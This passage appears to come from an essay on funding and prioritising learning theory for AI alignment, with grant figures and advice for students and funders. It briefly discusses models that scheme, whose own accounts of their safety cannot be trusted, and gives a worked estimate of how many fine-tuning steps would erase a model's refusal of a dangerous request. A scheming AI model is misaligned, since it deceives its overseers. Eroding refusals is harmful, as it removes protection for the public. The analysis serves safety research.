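The scaling-law results give some support to the view that data matter, because Cagnetta and colleagues calculated their exponents from measurements of text. Liu and Gore claim that data hardly matter, and their claim concerns larger models. Alignment researchers don't have to wait for this disagreement to be settled. They mostly want to know which training examples make a model behave badly, and attribution and reweighting can already partly answer that without a general theory of data.

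### Who pays, and why

Some funders support the theory as basic science. In 2025 the Simons Foundation, a private charity, launched a Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation under the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli. Its members will treat AI as a complex physical system to understand and improve how large networks learn and reason (Pehlevan Group, *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*, 2025). The collaboration can receive up to $2 million a year for four years, or up to about $118,000 a year for each of its 17 lead researchers, including university overheads. It may continue for another three years. The foundation's announcement doesn't mention safety.

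UK AISI funds theory for safety reasons. Its agenda argues that if researchers could forecast when a model will start to scheme, or which learning-rate schedule will lead to harmful behaviour, developers could intervene before any harm is done and before they pay for the training run. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the organizers of UK AISI's grant programme deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community underrates.

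UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total programme funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants, which average about £450,000. The projects range from mathematics to economics, and learning theory is only one of the fields.

One of the grants went to Ganguli and Eva Silverstein, both members of the Simons collaboration. They are testing an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. The weights it finds are meant to follow a known probability distribution. This matters for the dispute about scheming, because with ordinary optimizers nobody knows how closely training resembles random sampling. Silverstein and Ganguli also want to find out whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler,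 misaligned ones. Even if they knew the distribution over weights, they would still need a way to recognize which weights belong to a schemer.

UK AISI had planned another round for the summer but now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization that also backs the Alignment Project, names inductive bias as one cause of misalignment. Many solutions can satisfy the training objective, and training may favour one that users wouldn't want.

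Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for proposals. It marked eight research areas as favourites, discouraged applications in three, and listed ten others, including "Theoretical study of inductive biases". Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, the problem Wu and colleagues work on, was a favourite. Its stated reason for both was that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of validated theories, and AI has no similar theory.

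Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records $1,557,000 in grants, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, to Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The Timaeus grants equal about an eighth of that estimate, which is a large share for a single theory. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

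### Opportunity cost and short timelines

The Simons Foundation's money would probably not have gone to alignment otherwise, so it takes little away from other alignment work. But a grant from an alignment budget displaces some of that work. UK AISI left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded, and some of them may have been better investments than more theory.

Time may be scarcer than money. Simon and colleagues list ten open questions, including how to predict scaling exponents and how to define a feature, and expect their programme can settle them in the next decade. In 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote that many researchers and developers expect human-level AI within a decade. If both are right, much of the theory will come too late to influence the first such systems.

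Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theory project has a 20% chance of success and takes eight years, while an experimental project has a 50% chance and takes two. If powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the theory project has a 43% chance of finishing before it arrives and the experimental one 81%. Their overall chances of helping are then about 9% and 41%, so the theory would have to be 4.7 times as valuable when it works to match the experimental project's expected value. If the yearly chance is 20%, it would have to be 9.5 times as valuable.

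Further investment could be justified. Open Philanthropy argues that many current safety techniques work only while an AI system can't outsmart the people overseeing it, and that making more capable systems safe will require a more principled theory of their behaviour. Funders who agree will accept a lower chance of success from theory, but those who mainly worry about the next few generations of models should prefer the experiments.

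μP provides an optimistic case for speed, because it went from a theorem to an established training method in about five years. But engineers could test μP by comparing losses after a few training runs. Nobody has an equally clear test for a theory of scheming, so such a theory would probably take longer to win acceptance.

### AI systems that do mathematics

Simon and colleagues argue against leaving theory to AI systems, even though systems that can prove research-level theorems make it easier to develop. They say that theory is already useful, and they expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, at least for a while. They add that humans will have to oversee AI systems, which is easier with a theory that humans can follow.

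The last reason is the most relevant to alignment. If a model might be scheming, we can't simply accept its own theory of why it isn't. A computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, but it can't confirm that the proof's assumptions describe the network in question. The kernel-limit theorem is correct, for example, but it doesn't describe ordinary image classifiers because their features change during training. Even with better theorem provers, someone has to test such assumptions on real networks.

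Automated mathematics could also make the theory's track record harder to judge, because a system could try a hundred sets of assumptions overnight until one reproduced a known result. Predictions published before an experiment would then matter even more.

### What should a student learn?

A student interested in alignment should learn the basic ideas, which require only undergraduate mathematics and some familiarity with deep learning. The most useful are probably the linear approximation behind the NTK, the counting argument for how updates grow with width, the 2/η threshold, and the formula for tracing outputs to training examples. All four help with reading papers, and the first two also help explain why a training run fails.

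Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to run simple experiments often, try several problems before settling on one, and learn general tools such as random matrix theory. They warn that conferences tend to reward technical complexity over simple insights. This is sound advice for someone who has already chosen the field, but it doesn't address whether to enter it.

A doctorate takes around five years, so a student who expects powerful AI soon should spend most of it on interpretability or safety experiments with trained models, and keep theory as a second skill. Students who are much better at mathematics than at experiments have a good reason to specialize in the theory. They would do best in inductive bias, singular learning theory or the estimation of rare behaviour, where alignment funders have shown interest.

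### What should a research group work on?

Theorists already working on this theory give up little by continuing, because they would need years to become equally good at something else. A group that already runs safety experiments would give up more by switching to the theory, and would do better to recruit one theorist.

Either kind of group should choose a question with a measurable answer. For example, UK AISI asks whether researchers can put an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training during later fine-tuning. The linear approximation is a starting point, because fine-tuning appears to be nearly linear.

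Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request because its score for refusing is 0.8 higher than its score for complying. In the linear approximation, one training step on a harmless example changes this gap by the learning rate times the error on the example times the kernel value between the example and the request. If these are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.02, the change is 0.0001, and 8,000 such steps in the same direction would erase the gap. Real forgetting should be slower, since errors shrink during training and some examples push the other way.

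A group could measure the kernel on a real model, publish the predicted number of steps, and then fine-tune the model. If the model started to comply after 500 steps, the linear approximation would have failed on a question that matters to developers. If the prediction held across several models, developers could check a fine-tuning dataset before using it.

### What should a funder support?

Foundations that support basic science have good reason to fund learning mechanics, regardless of its value for safety. Alignment funders can therefore leave most of the general theory to those foundations and fund work connecting it to safety questions.

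That supports modest grants with conditions. A funder could ask theorists to state what result would contradict their claim, publish the prediction before anyone runs the experiment, and work with a team that studies trained models. It could also set aside part of each budget for a second group to repeat the test.

How much to invest should depend on when the funder expects powerful AI. If that is within about five years, the best candidates are methods that already run on real models, such as data attribution and reweighting training data. A funder who expects it to take 15 years or more can also support work on inductive bias and on optimizers with predictable results. In either case, a review after about three years would be sensible. If by then no theory has predicted a safety-relevant measurement on a trained language model better than a curve fitted to smaller models, the money should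 go elsewhere.
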